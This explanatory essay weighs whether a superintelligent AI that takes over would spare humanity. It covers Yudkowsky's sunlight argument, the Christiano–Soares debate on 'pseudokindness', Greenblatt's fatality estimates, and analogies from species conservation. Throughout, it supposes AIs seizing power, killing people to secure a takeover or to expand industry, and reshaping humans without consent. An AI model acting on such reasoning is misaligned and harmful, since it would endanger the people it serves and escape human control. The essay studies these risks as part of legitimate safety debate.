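When sunlight has traveled the distance d from the Sun to Earth, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth, with radius R, blocks a disk with an area of πR². Earth's share of the light is therefore

πR² / (4πd²) = R² / (4d²)

Earth has a radius of about 6.4 million meters and orbits about 150 billion meters from the Sun, so it receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output.

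In MIRI's essay on sunlight, Yudkowsky argues that asking an AI to leave a gap in its solar collectors so that sunlight can reach Earth is like asking Bernard Arnault, head of the luxury goods company LVMH, for $77 of his $170 billion, and that Arnault would refuse.

Yudkowsky's point is that an agent won't give up even a tiny share of its wealth for something it has no interest in, which is narrower than a claim that the rich are stingy. Arnault could easily spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted one, but his wanting it would explain the purchase far better than his $170 billion would. Even if he handed out $77 at random until he ran out of money, he could do it only about 2.2 billion times, and there are many more things than that to spend $77 on.

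Yudkowsky adds that an AI that cared about people wouldn't need a large solar system to sustain them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 billion watts would power everyone alive, less than 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

People might not be able to keep their sunlight by paying for it. According to the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but the law doesn't prevent the stronger country from gaining more by seizing the other's land. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia and Sylvania each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, this takes Freedonia 26 hours of work and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia bakes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, it takes them 25 and 45 hours. Trade saves Freedonia only one hour, so if seizing Sylvania's land would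 save it two, it would do better to seize the land. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if people could turn Earth's sunlight into something a superintelligence valued more than whatever it could make with the same light.

### When the gain is only a billionth

Replying to a similar argument in a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humanity. He thinks the delay from sparing humans would matter more than the lost sunlight. An AI that expanded industry as fast as possible would wreck Earth's climate and kill many people in the process, and keeping Earth livable might slow it down by about a month.

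The expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so an AI that sets out later can reach fewer of them. As a rough check, if the loss were spread evenly over ten billion years, a month's delay would put one part in 120 billion of those galaxies out of reach, which is within Christiano's range.

He argues that when preserving humans takes so small a share of an AI's resources, an AI that even slightly wanted people to live would keep them alive, and one that slightly wanted them dead would kill them. He points out that people would devote more than a trillionth of their resources to all sorts of things, including treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's example of an agent with no preference at all about whether people live, but the two disagree about how likely such an agent is.

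The low estimate of what the AI would give up also assumes that the AI is patient. The discount rate, which determined how many whales Colin Clark's owner would keep, matters here too. At a rate of 5 percent a year, a month's delay would reduce the value of everything the AI hopes to gain by about 0.4 percent, which is about four million times as much as a billionth.

Christiano thinks it is possible that AIs will kill people for resources out of pure indifference, but he considers three other causes more likely:

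- AI systems may fight each other. Moving a few days faster adds almost nothing to what all the AIs will eventually have, but it could give one of them a much larger share. He thinks this is the likeliest cause.
- A fairly weak AI may kill people while taking over, either to carry out a threat or because it can't otherwise be sure that they won't stop it.
- An AI may have preferences that conflict with human survival. It might want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data center, or it might just dislike people.

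Competition between AIs would resemble the race between whaling companies, which killed whales that a single patient owner would have left alive. Each AI might be willing to accept a month's delay to spare Earth, yet be unable to do so without falling behind the others.

Soares replied that he doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could more easily gain a decisive lead. In his post, he also argues that an AI would have a reason to kill people because a species that has built one superintelligence might build a rival. Christiano agrees that killing people might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict. But he thinks an advanced civilization could make itself almost perfectly safe from humans using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

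He has never presented the fact that preserving humans would take few resources as a reason to relax. In September 2026, when he joined OpenAI's board, he wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment. In that case "most people could die," as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported.

### Estimates of how many people would die

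Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimates the danger from each cause in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He assumes that AIs acting flagrantly against their developers' intentions have seized nearly all power.

| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die | 15% |
| AIs want people dead or drastically changed | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
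| The takeover itself | About 25% of people die on average, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% |
| All causes | About 50% of people die on average | 25% |

Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative subject, but he shows how he got the first row. He puts the chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85 percent, since they might care about people or someone else, such as an alien civilization, might reward them. He gives a 20 percent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, for instance because the AIs were impatient or racing each other. That leaves about a 70 percent chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He lowers the remaining risk from about 30 percent to 25 because AIs might have stronger motives or might not want to expand quickly.

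In a later comment on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he was less optimistic. He gave perhaps a 35 percent chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity or do something equally bad to them, and perhaps a 25 percent chance of something "effectively like extinction." It isn't clear whether the second figure covers expansion alone, which would raise his estimate from 15 percent, or all causes, which would leave it unchanged. He gives only about a 35 percent chance that AIs would care enough on their own to spend more than one part in ten billion of their resources on keeping people alive, so a lot of his hope depends on others rewarding them for it.

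These figures are guesses, and other people's differ widely. A reader who shared many of his intuitions couldn't honestly put more than a 10 to 15 percent chance on AIs having even a slight reason to preserve people.

Another reader questioned whether an agent that cares slightly about something will devote a slight share of its resources to it. If he values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents, he spends his whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1 percent of it on apples. If sparing Earth meant giving up one galaxy, an AI might similarly consider what else it could do with that galaxy, however many it already had. Greenblatt replied that he means the kind of caring that leads an agent to set aside a share. He added that even people who mostly try to maximize total welfare probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

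Humans seem sometimes to set aside a small budget for other species and sometimes to weigh preserving them against other uses of the same resources. The Atlanta shoppers offered about the same amount however many birds the nets would save, as if they had a small budget for birds. When Congress exempted the Tellico Dam, it compared two uses of one valley and chose the reservoir. An AI that reasoned like the shoppers would probably spare people, but one that reasoned like Congress might not.

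### Species that would have been cheap to save

In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares note that conservation often loses when it conflicts with another goal, but they set this aside because better technology might remove the conflict. If sparing humanity would take a billionth of an AI's resources, the closer comparison is with species that people could have saved cheaply. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people rally around cute pandas while unappealing species, such as the gastric-brooding frog and the giant earwig, die out in obscurity.

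The gastric-brooding frog is a poor example. Biologists described the first of its two species in the 1970s and were fascinated that the mother raised her young in her stomach and stopped producing acid while she did. Some hoped it would help them treat ulcers. Nobody has seen that species in the wild since 1981, or the second since 1985. The most likely cause is a fungal disease that scientists didn't identify until the late 1990s, so people probably lost the frogs through ignorance.

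The giant earwig fits better. It lived under stones on Saint Helena, an island in the South Atlantic, where people carried off the stones for building and introduced rats and other predators. The last confirmed live sighting was in 1967, and later searches found only remains. Few people were paying attention, and those who were may not have known how close it was to extinction.

A bat called the Christmas Island pipistrelle is a clearer case of neglect. Biologists recorded its decline from the 1990s and urged the Australian government to let them start a captive colony. By the time the government agreed in 2009, the biologists could find only one bat, and they failed to catch it. But people do sometimes save unappealing species cheaply. In 2001 biologists found about two dozen Lord Howe Island stick insects, long thought extinct, on a rock in the Pacific, and zookeepers have since bred thousands.

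A superintelligence would probably notice people and know that boiling the oceans would harm them, so the frog is weak evidence of what it would do. The bat is a more worrying precedent. Greenblatt says that humans and their organizations hardly ever do a good job of pursuing tiny priorities that take few resources and are unrelated to their other work. He thinks it possible but unlikely that an AI would slightly want to save people and never act on it.

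### Saving the species and saving its members

An AI could preserve humanity and still kill nearly everyone. Conservationists usually care more about populations than about individual animals. To save the California condor, biologists caught every bird left in the wild. In 2024 US officials approved a plan to shoot up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years because they were crowding out the northern spotted owl. Both decisions may well be right, but the people who made them gave little weight to the condors' freedom or the barred owls' lives.

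An AI that wanted only to prevent human extinction might preserve a few thousand people and leave about eight billion unprotected.

Humans also try to get rid of some species. Yudkowsky and Soares mention the mosquitoes that carry malaria, which kills half a million children a year. Another example is the screwworm fly, whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals. Governments spent decades driving it out of North and Central America by releasing sterilized males.

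### An edited humanity

An AI that wanted to preserve everyone might still want to change them. Yudkowsky and Soares ask what people would do about parasites if they could redesign any animal. Some wasps lay their eggs inside living prey, and the larvae eat their way out. Most people would probably want the larvae to at least numb their victims, or the wasps to lay their eggs in plants instead. They would still be preserving nature, but altered to suit their other values. An AI with a similar fondness for humans might find some human states of mind as repellent as people find the larvae. It might then breed humans who never feel lonely or who have no music.

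Nobody knows what people would do with that much power over nature. The animals people are fondest of, such as dogs, are among those they have changed the most, and some dog breeds now have faces so flat that they struggle to breathe. But many people who love wolves want them to stay wild. Fondness can lead people either to remake an animal or to leave it alone, so humans would have reason to care which of these an AI that was fond of them would do.

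Greenblatt's estimates include some of these outcomes, since he counts a person as dead if an AI changes her into someone very different without her informed consent.

The resources an AI would need to preserve people also depend on how it does so. Greenblatt thinks keeping Earth as it is would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's long-run resources. Keeping people alive in shelters while the AI boiled the oceans would take less, and keeping only computer copies of their minds might take about a trillionth. So an AI that cared only a little about people might choose a form of survival that many of them would hate.

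### Pseudokindness

Soares made a broader objection in his exchange with Christiano under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. He called Christiano's measure "pseudokindness" because he thought "kindness" had too many other associations. An agent can spend resources on giving weaker agents what they want in many ways, and he expects few of them to be good for people. For example, an AI might grant everyone's wishes without any guidance, so that only the most careful people survived. Or it might try to satisfy a baby's preferences, and the baby might never grow up.

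*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, gives more examples, which Yudkowsky and Soares offer as illustrations, not forecasts. An AI might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. An AI that shared every human value except the love of novelty might make people repeat the same best day forever.

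Soares doubts that even humans are pseudokind. He might pay $5 to give all the fish in the world what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into creatures that understand friendship. An agent can care about something and never spend anything on it, because it always has a better use for the same resources.

Christiano had opened the exchange by arguing that people care what animals themselves want. They care a little about real cows getting what they want, and they try not to do anything the cows would find perverse if they understood it. If people only liked the look of cows, he argued, some improved cow-shaped object could satisfy them better. After Soares raised his doubts, Christiano answered that most people would try something else if the creatures they were trying to help hated the help. He thinks some utilitarians might press on, but that this is unusual.

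He imagines a weak species that can talk, waiting for humans to arrive. One of them hopes that humans will leave it a trillionth of the universe to live in as it likes. Another is sure that humans will have strong opinions about its society and will transform it in a way about as bad as being murdered. Christiano thinks the second is wrong about humans. Soares worries less that the creatures would dislike humans' help than that they would approve of each step and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. Another participant asks why someone with that worry couldn't leave the creatures alone.

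People have not always left each other alone, even when asked to. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, governments in Canada, the United States and Australia took Indigenous children from their families to raise them in a way of life officials considered better. Many officials believed they were helping, and the removals continued for generations although parents objected. Governments in all three countries later apologized, which suggests that people do come to care what others wanted, though sometimes only after harming them.

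A participant in the same exchange described a different limit to human kindness. He loathes factory farming and would spend a large part of his own resources to end it. He wishes chickens well, but wouldn't mind a future without them. An AI that felt this way about humans might treat everyone now alive very well but see no reason for another generation to exist.
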